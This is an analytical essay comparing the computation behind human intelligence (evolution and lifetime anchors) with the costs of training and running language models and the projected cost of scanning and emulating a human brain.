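The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that training a network corresponds to a single lifetime of learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for training and running a network, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. In his analogy, evolution corresponds to the programmers' work of writing the code, so it has no counterpart in the computation.

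Byrnes argues that automated search works well for finding programs like image classifiers, which can be run millions of times with little compute and are far too complicated to write by hand. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because testing one can tie up a supercomputer for weeks, and he thinks the principles behind them are simple enough for people to work out. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and experimented, rather than breeding generations of flying machines. Pope also considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

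On this view, the learning that a copy skips took about one lifetime of computation. The engineers' work also has costs, in salaries and experiments, but the usual measure of training compute leaves them out.

Zador gives evolution a much larger share. He argues that an animal's own experience supplies only a small fraction of the information behind its behavior. He imagines one species born with 98% of its adult ability and another born with 50% that needs a month to learn the rest. If they end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Selection therefore favors making innate whatever stays useful from one generation to the next.

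He also doubts that children could learn as networks do. Developers used more than ten million labeled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every second for several months to get as many answers.

Much of Zador's evidence comes from spiders, mice and other animals that mature quickly, and he acknowledges that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other species. Human professional skills depend more on experience than a spider's abilities do. But Zador points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, whereas the basic organization of the neocortex, which supports much of human intelligence, was in place about 100 million years ago. If reasoning and language were a late and fairly easy addition, evolution had already encoded most of what was hard to develop in the genome.

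Byrnes and Zador disagree about what the genome mainly contains. If it holds a general learning algorithm plus a few settings, engineers can write their own version, and Byrnes's comparison works. If it also holds a lot of specific knowledge, a network has to get that knowledge from another source. Shuvaev and colleagues showed that compact rules can encode a finished skill, but nobody has measured how much of each kind of information the human genome holds.

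The genome can hold about 6×10^9 bits. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a brain learns no more than about 10^11 bits, even though it has around 10^14 synapses. A lifetime might therefore add more than ten times as much information as the genome can hold, using 10^17 times less computation than evolution did. Dividing Cotra's totals by these amounts gives at least 10^13 FLOP for each bit a person learns and about 10^31 for each bit the genome can hold.

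Some of the genome's bits may have been extremely hard to find, and a good learning rule could be far more useful than a good memory for faces. But a difference of 18 orders of magnitude in computation per bit also suggests that evolution found them very inefficiently.

### How solid is 10^41?

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which it was inefficient from an engineer's point of view. Much of its selection was for other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Larger brains used more energy and took longer to mature, so even a useful gain in intelligence could die out. Cotra adds that survival was a noisy test of ability, and that populations were as large as their habitats could support, probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

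Trained networks provide some evidence that engineers can be more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, which nematodes would perform in a hundredth of a second at the rate Cotra estimates. If engineers were no more efficient, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons.

Nobody knows how much computation a better search would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16. The last figure is what a human brain does in ten seconds, which shows how little the estimate constrains the answer.

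Cotra's estimate may instead be too low, because it counts only nervous systems. Animals evolved in a physical world, and anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of how much computation this would take. Nuño Sempere suggested a world as simple as the video game Minecraft, which would add only about 5×10^27 FLOP over the whole period, a negligible amount compared with 10^41. At the other extreme, the blogger Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one operation per atom per second, that comes to 10^60 FLOP, and Ahuja and Schmidt think each atom would actually take much more computation.

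Shulman and Bostrom reply that the best place to evolve intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning could be both simpler and more effective. Even a fairly rich world might fit within the estimate. Doubling Cotra's figure would provide another 10^25 FLOP/s for the surroundings, which is about 2×10^10 FLOP/s for every square meter of the Earth but only 10^4 FLOP/s per nematode. Their argument therefore holds only if most of the worms can live in a very crude world.

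Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from the energy that Earth receives from the sun, rather than by counting animals. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. After allowing for the inefficiency of real systems and for energy that evolution never used, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain or the whole body, which gave 6×10^40 FLOP using the brain and 2×10^40 FLOP using the body.

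Those results are close to Cotra's, but the agreement is only modest support because converting a brain's energy into FLOP also requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Nor does the method determine how much computation the environment would require, since, as Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

The hardest objection to assess is that Earth may have been lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had evolved on theirs. They could learn from their history how intelligence evolved, but not how often evolution fails to produce it. Anyone rerunning evolution might therefore need to simulate a vast number of planets.

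Shulman and Bostrom show that how strong this objection is depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favor theories on which more observers like them exist. This makes it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, though they admit that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption on its own, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. All of those observers live where intelligence evolved, so the mere fact that it evolved here is no evidence of how hard it was.

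Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use, although the last ancestor that humans share with octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Evolving these abilities from a simple nervous system was therefore probably not a fluke, but the origin of the nervous system itself might have been, and so might the final step to human ability.

The timing of evolution is another clue. If many people each have an hour to open several locks by trial and error, the few who succeed will spend similar amounts of time on each hard lock, and the time they have left will be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests that evolution involved a small number of improbable steps. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of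 planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

A small number of steps doesn't rule out enormous luck, because any one of them could have been extremely unlikely. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that luck raises the evolution anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, and perhaps not at all if the relevant abilities emerged within the last ten million years. The estimate relies heavily on Hanson's model.

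### What the gap means for the value of a copy

Evolution's luck and waste matter to somebody who wants to repeat it, but not to somebody copying a brain, because the search is over and its result is available to scan. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution actually used and the computation people would need to produce human-level intelligence by a similar process. The value of a copy depends on a third quantity, the least computation needed to get the same abilities by any available method.

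At $2 an hour and its advertised speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 performs about 1.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar. At that price, the lifetime anchor would cost around $560,000. Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^27 FLOP would cost $560 million, and her short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP would cost $5.6 trillion. The evolution anchor would cost 5.6×10^22 dollars, or more than 500 million years of the world's current economic output.

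If a network could learn as efficiently as a child from a starting point that engineers already know how to write, copying a brain would save less than a million dollars of computation. If the only alternative were to rerun evolution, nobody could afford it, so copying would have no competitor. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that her long-horizon hypothesis, or one requiring less computation, would prove correct. But nearly all of her estimates far exceeded any budget, so by her numbers a copy would have been extremely valuable.

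That value can fall, however, because training takes less computation whenever engineers find a better algorithm, while evolution's 10^41 FLOP is fixed. Byrnes points out that AI developers, unlike early humans, have a culture full of ideas to draw on, so networks can get part of the inheritance by training on what people have already written. A particular person's memories are an exception, since no general training run would reproduce them. For skills that a network can learn, the comparison should count as savings only the computation developers would need to train the network (*T*), however much evolution used to produce the brain.

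## What does a machine-learning system pay to be trained and run?

For a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, developers can estimate the costs of training and running from a few numbers they know in advance. The usual approximations are:

- **training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text**
- **inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token read or written**

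To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. During training, the algorithm then works backward through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The count leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows with text length.

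The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their parameters are divided into many blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, although the machine still has to keep all the blocks in memory.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the relevant figures for its model V3 in a technical report in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

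**6 × 3.7×10^10 × 1.48×10^13 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP**

This stage took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, which comes to $5.3 million at $2 an hour. The chips therefore averaged about 35% of their advertised 16-bit speed. At that efficiency a dollar buys about 6×10^17 FLOP, a third of what it would buy at full speed, so the 10^24 FLOP of the lifetime anchor would cost $1.6 million instead of $560,000.

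Running V3 takes 2 × 3.7×10^10, or 7.4×10^10, FLOP per token. Processing about 44 trillion tokens for users, three times the number in the training text, would take as much computation as training the model did.

### The largest training runs

Leading American companies no longer publish these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP. That is about 500 times the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, and half the 10^27 FLOP that Cotra thought a network would need if it learned roughly as people do.

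At V3's efficiency and $2 an hour, Grok 4's training would have cost about $800 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time and also puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The conversion from FLOP to dollars works for a smaller model too. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost about $58 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it cost a few tens of millions. The agreement is only loose, since Epoch AI had to infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores.

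According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Most of the difference comes from better chips, which have offered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At 3.5-fold a year, costs would have risen about 40-fold between 2023 and 2026, but Poleg's chart shows only a tenfold rise. Either growth in spending on single runs has slowed, or the database is missing the most expensive recent runs. Grok 4 is well over a year old, and another year of fivefold growth would have brought the largest run to 2.5×10^27 FLOP.

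### What the final run leaves out

All these figures are for final runs, which produce the released models. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out what share of the research budget went to final runs at three companies. They could include MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, because both had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

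| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models. Without those models, the share falls to about 12%, although that is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research behind them. The percentages are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

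In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high scores. The formula based on training text omits this computation. Denain and Wu include it in the final run, so it isn't part of the missing 90% at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning also uses hardware inefficiently, because the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu's main text assumes that it reaches 5 to 20% of a chip's advertised speed, but their appendix gives 1 to 10%. They assume 15 to 35% for ordinary training, so a FLOP costs considerably more in reinforcement learning under either assumption.

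This stage has grown quickly. DeepSeek reported spending only about $294,000 on it to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. xAI indicated that this stage used about as much compute for Grok 4 as the training on text.

If OpenAI's ratio held for Grok 4, an $800 million training run would imply around $8 billion for the whole effort. Attributing all of that to one model would be too much, since the same experiments inform later models and competitors can learn from the results. The industry's total spending is still large. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

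### Experiments as a search

Experiments partly serve the same purpose as Zador's outer loop, which evolution carries out over generations. Researchers vary the architecture, the learning algorithm or the mix of data, train a model with each version, and use the better versions in the next generation. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained the expense in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying that a company wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a long and costly run.

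Training at a larger scale doesn't make up for poor training methods. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements that other companies had found by experiment.

Byrnes compared evolution to the work of writing a learning algorithm, and these budgets suggest that this work takes a good deal of computation as well as thought. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs in 2024 would have rented 2.25 billion H100-hours, or at most 8×10^27 FLOP. But the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is more than ten trillion times larger, so adding up every company's experiments over many years would hardly narrow the gap.

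Researchers need much less computation for their search than evolution did, partly because they have reasons for what they try and can test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. They are also searching for less, because a genome passes on innate skills along with a way of learning, whereas an experiment usually passes on only a training recipe. A new model has to get its knowledge from another source, which for language models is mostly text.

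### Do networks skip learning too?

A person would need about 150,000 years to read V3's training text at the speed Cotra assumed for GPT-3's. Much of that text records things that people took a long time to find out. A textbook gives the proof of a theorem without the failed attempts, and a programmer's published code may have taken weeks to debug. A network that learns to predict such text can pick up the results without repeating the search. On this argument, a network acquires what people have already learned, much as an emulation does, but from many people's writing instead of one person's brain.

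In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described pretraining, the long stage of learning from text, as a "crappy evolution" in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*, and an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Like Zador with his colt, he gave the example of a newborn zebra, which can run within minutes. Engineers have no practical way to rerun the evolution that prepared the zebra, so they train networks to imitate documents from the internet instead. This gives a network enough of a start for reinforcement learning to improve it.

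Karpathy thinks that during pretraining a network both memorizes facts and learns general methods for solving problems from patterns in the text. He would like to keep the methods and remove much of the memorized knowledge, which he suspects holds models back.

His post was a response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had been on the same podcast that September. Sutton doesn't accept that imitation gives a useful start. He thinks a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An animal has goals, so it can tell from the consequences whether it acted well. Sutton thinks predicting text provides no such goal, and that without one there is no standard for judging whether the model's supposed knowledge is right or wrong. He also denies that animals learn mainly by imitation. Squirrels get by without schooling, and he thinks infants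 learn by trying things. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human knowledge, because experience is not limited in the way human knowledge is.

Karpathy agreed that human text is finite and biased, but he thought Sutton underestimated how much animals are born with. On cost, Karpathy has the better case. Reinforcement learning gives a model the goal and the test against reality that Sutton asks for, and developers apply it to models that have already learned from text. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct program, so it would have hardly any successes to learn from. Models trained in both stages can complete day-long software tasks, which would be hard to explain if the text had given them no useful start.

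Sutton's criticism applies better to the period after training, when, as Dupoux and his co-authors complained, a model stops learning. Paying for a training run, however large, does not provide a worker that keeps learning on the job.

Text also leaves out most physical skills and the small judgments people make without noticing. A good enough brain scan would capture these along with the person's memories.

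The cost of training a network doesn't include the work of the people who wrote its training text, just as the cost of an emulation doesn't include the upbringing of the person it copies. The network doesn't have to rediscover what those people knew, but it still has to learn it from the text, which is what the training compute is for. Networks can also learn from each other's output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models on them.

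### Paying in advance or paying per use

Developers can move part of the cost from running a model to training it, or the other way around. A smaller model is cheaper for every token it handles, but needs more training text to reach the same quality. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed training budget. Their example was Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI later fitted a corrected formula to the same experiments, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024):

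**error = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366**

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.82, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The other two terms come from the model's limited size and training data, so more data can make up for fewer parameters.

A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would need about 2.6 times as much text to reach the same error. Training it would take about 30% more computation, but processing each token afterward would take half as much. The smaller model would use less computation overall after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is not many for a popular product. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, although the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model may differ. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak)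 training scaling laws* estimates that GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all smaller than the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

A reasoning model shifts computation from training to use. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token of those steps takes as much computation as a token of the answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of 500, the output takes 21 times as much computation as the answer alone. The added reasoning means a smaller model can solve problems that would otherwise have needed a larger one. OpenAI had typically used about 100 times more training compute for each new numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected that to be an exception.

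### How fast the price falls

The price of a given level of performance has dropped much faster than the price of chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

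This rate isn't constant. When a level of performance is new, its price falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Progress was also faster in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than in games, at 7- to 10-fold. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Epoch AI of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

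These figures are all prices, which may fall because a company accepts losses or smaller profits. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that finishing open-ended work involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and that these probably get cheaper more slowly. Shortages could also interfere with the fall in prices. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

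Chips that improve by 49% a year account for only a small part of a 13-fold fall. The remaining factor of about nine comes from better models, better software and competition. Cheaper chips would also help an emulation, but a better way of training small language models would not help a simulation that has to represent 170 trillion synapses.

### What one running model needs

One running instance here means a single session that runs without a break, which is how *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an AI agent. It runs 168 hours a week, about as many hours as four full-time employees work in total. Leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so V3 is again the easiest place to start.

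At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Eight H100s hold only 640, but eight H200s, a version with more memory, hold 1,128. The smallest practical machine is therefore a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, even for one user.

In practice, many sessions share the server because they all use the same fixed parameters. Each session needs its own memory only for the text it is processing, which takes about 70 kilobytes per token in V3, or 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The remaining 457 gigabytes can hold about 65 such sessions, so each needs about an eighth of a chip.

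Memory also limits speed. An H200 with full memory takes about 29 milliseconds to read all of it, and it must read nearly all of it for each new round of tokens, so every session is limited to about 34 tokens a second. At that speed, one session uses only 2.5×10^12 FLOP/s, far below Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for the brain. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

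Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents simultaneously. Li and Bye calculate that the same memory could run about 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. A frontier session therefore takes between 11 and 58 times as much hardware as a V4 Pro session. If V4 Pro needs about as much hardware per session as V3, which is only a guess, a frontier agent would occupy between one and seven H200s. The true number may be lower, since Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the price of an hour of agent work, which can include profit.

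An emulation that keeps every synapse would need about 40,000 H100s for a single instance. If its copies kept learning, they could not share memory the way sessions of a language model do, because each copy's synapses would soon differ and would have to be stored separately.

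## What does it cost to scan a brain?

Anyone building an emulation would pay for a brain scan instead of a training run, and would spend most of the money on microscopes, chemicals and labor.

A brain scan needs enough detail to follow the thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. These are about 50 nanometers across, while synapses are 200 to 800 nanometers wide. To follow the axons, researchers need to image the brain in cubes, called voxels, 10 to 20 nanometers on a side. At 10 nanometers, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimeters contains about 1.2×10^21 voxels. A map of the Earth's whole surface with that many pixels would have pixels less than a millimeter wide.

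### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Scanning a brain starts at death, when a team pumps chemicals through it to fix its structure in place. The team then removes the brain and cuts it into pieces small enough for stains to soak in.

The next steps depend on the microscope. For an electron microscope, the team stains the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible. Then they either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometers thick or repeatedly photograph the surface of a block of tissue and shave that surface off. For a light microscope, they embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. Then they stain the tissue with fluorescent dyes and antibodies and image it through an ordinary lens.

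The remaining steps are the same for both. Software aligns the images, which must be done very accurately because an axon one millimeter long crosses 50,000 slices that are each 20 nanometers thick. Software then works out which voxels belong to the same neuron and where the synapses are. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons into one, so human proofreaders find and correct the errors.

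Electron microscopes easily reach the necessary resolution. The fastest scan with 91 beams and average 100 to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. But they show shape and very little chemistry. Different receptor proteins look identical, and according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, researchers can tag only one or two proteins per section. Gap junctions, where two cells connect electrically, are also hard to make out.

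Light microscopes normally blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometers, but swelling the tissue 16- to 24-fold makes synapses large enough to see. The most advanced version of this method, LICONN (Tavakoli et al., 2025), resolves about 20 nanometers across and 50 in depth. The method's main advantage is that antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same images, which shows, for example, whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. Researchers have marked about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, but not in a whole brain. However, swelling can distort the tissue, and LICONN is slow, at 17 million voxels a second.

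### The cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Schons gives a similar figure for fruit flies. If the drop from $16,500 to $100 took 38 years, the cost fell by an average of about 13% a year, whereas the price of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling by a factor of 13 each year.

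A mouse brain is much harder to scan. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping a whole one with electron microscopes. According to Schons, the plan projected $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and $7–21 billion for proofreading. It also included $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024). The total is between $8 billion and $22 billion.

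Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours for each of its 70 million neurons. That may be optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting just the local branches of one pyramidal neuron, among the hardest types to trace, takes about 40 hours. They also put the cost of proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", citing the same Wellcome report. At the $10 an hour they give for outsourced proofreaders, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion, so the $1 billion figure may be based on a different wage.

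The table compares these figures with plans and estimates for scans that nobody has yet done. The human estimates cover imaging only.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million |
| Mouse, Wellcome's projection | 70 million | $115–315 | $8–22 billion |
| Mouse, E11 Bio's target | 70 million | $1.40 | $100 million |
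| Human, electron microscopy | 86 billion | $1.20 | $100 billion |
| Human, optimized expansion | 86 billion | $0.05 | $4 billion |

### Where the field stands in 2026

In September 2026 an international team published the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Berg, Beckett and colleagues had released a preliminary version in October 2025, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Google's software traced the neurons, and experts at Cambridge and at Janelia, a research campus in the United States, proofread and labeled them.

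The map has 166,700 neurons, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron. Researchers have already used an earlier map, of a female fly's brain, to run simple models of feeding and grooming. That map had about 140,000 neurons, and UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading it took 33 person-years, which is about 28 minutes per neuron at the same hours. The two totals may not cover the same tasks, but they show no sign that the human work per neuron fell between the two maps.

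The cost of proofreading may soon fall a great deal. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects combinations that don't look like real cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it increased proofreaders' output 84-fold on high-quality images, but other researchers still have to show that it works as well on other data. PATHFINDER appeared about five months before the preliminary male fly map, so proofreaders probably used older tools for most of their work on that map.

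For mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimeter of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS Consortium first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025). The researchers then cut the tissue into 28,000 slices and charted 523 million connections (Zimmer, *New York Times*, 2025). Proofreaders had fully corrected only about 1,700 of the map's roughly 100,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report. The US National Institutes of Health is funding scans of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

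E11 Bio, the nonprofit where Payne works, hopes to map a whole mouse brain within about five years for $100 million. Its method gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that works as a barcode, so software can match two pieces of a neuron even if the fiber between them is missing. Payne's 2024 demonstration used 18 proteins, which allow 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse brain.

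The barcodes also have to be in place before death. Researchers use viruses to carry the genes for the proteins into the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a leading virus for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of cells. Barcoding a human brain this way would mean genetically modifying nearly every neuron of a living person.

### Pricing a human scan

The 2026 LessWrong post starts from a calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues. At 10-nanometer resolution, a mouse brain has about 5×10^17 voxels, which 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would take about four years to scan. This is a projection, although the post says that the scan "took" four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, and the post estimates the cost at around $100 billion.

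An estimate of about $100 billion looks low at current prices. If each microscope lasts five years, the scan needs 38,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of one at $0.5–10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance, which would make the total $38–760 billion. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging cost for a mouse brain by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion. Schons also estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring diagram, but he multiplies the cost for a mouse by only 1,000 and assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading.

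Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper because it uses light microscopes, which are simpler machines. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimeters of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. ExA-SPIM, a faster type of light microscope, captures voxels 56 times as quickly, which would reduce the scan to 16,000 microscope-years. Each of these microscopes costs $175,000–250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost up to $4 billion and finish the scan in a year.

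Nobody has built this combination, though. ExA-SPIM's resolution is still too low to trace every neuron, and the post assumes that the microscope would keep its speed with tissue prepared as in LICONN.

The post's appendix gives a lower figure for the same 16,000 microscopes, $1–2 billion plus consumables, because it counts only the parts, while the main text uses the price that laboratories pay for a finished instrument. The parts would cost an estimated $50,000–100,000 per microscope if bought in bulk. The appendix gives no price for the gels, dyes and antibodies, or for the labor of 1,500 to 4,000 workers. At $100,000 a year each, the workers would add $150–400 million.

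The cost of the chemicals is harder to estimate. The appendix divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter, so every $1,000 of chemicals per block would add $1.2 billion. A one-millimeter cube that expands 16-fold in each direction has a volume of about four milliliters, not the four liters given in the appendix, so the wet lab could be much smaller than the appendix suggests. But the expansion methods that Zanichelli and colleagues describe typically start from slices only 50 to 70 micrometers thick. If each block had to be cut into 14 to 20 of these slices, the handling would take far more labor.

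Two other assumptions could change the $4 billion estimate substantially. The estimate includes the full price of every microscope, even though the scan lasts only one year. If the microscopes ran for four years, 4,000 of them would be enough, costing $1 billion. The cost also depends on how many proteins are read, because one pass can show only four to six. Reading 20 would take four or five passes, and costs should rise in proportion, according to the post.

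Proofreading could easily cost more than all of this. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron in a cubic millimeter of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped in 2024. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or $3 trillion at $10 an hour. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometers an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or $180 billion at the same wage. The $4 billion estimate is therefore realistic only if software can do almost all the proofreading by itself. Many of the experts Schons interviewed expect this fairly soon.

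### The computing bill

Replacing proofreaders with software moves more of the cost into computation, where a scan already has a substantial bill. According to the post, tracing neurons takes between 10^3 and 10^5 FLOP per voxel, depending on the method:

- **Cheaper method:** 10^21 voxels × 10^3 FLOP = 10^24 FLOP
- **More expensive method:** 10^21 voxels × 10^5 FLOP = 10^26 FLOP

The lower figure, 10^24 FLOP, happens to equal the lifetime anchor for a brain's first 32 years, and the higher one, 10^26 FLOP, is a fifth of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. On H100s running at full speed, at $2 an hour each, the computation would cost between $560,000 and $56 million. The post gives a maximum of $5 million because it converts 10^26 FLOP into 300 years on one H100, but the correct figure is more than 3,000 years.

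Even $56 million may be far too low. Wellcome's plan allows $800 million for aligning and tracing a mouse brain, whereas by the post's figures, tracing one would cost about $28,000 with the more expensive method. Some of the difference must come from costs other than tracing, such as image alignment and staff. But the gap is nearly 30,000-fold, and the post gives no source for its figure of 10^5 FLOP per voxel, so that figure may also be too low. Payne expects newer methods to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper than in Wellcome's plan. If the whole $800 million fell that much and then scaled with brain size, aligning and tracing a human brain would still cost $19–190 billion. The computation could therefore cost anywhere from less than a single electron microscope to more than the entire expansion scan.

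Storage is easier to price. At one byte per voxel, the images fill about 10^21 bytes, or a zettabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes, which would take up roughly 15% of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compressing one zettabyte 100-fold leaves 10 exabytes, or ten million terabytes:

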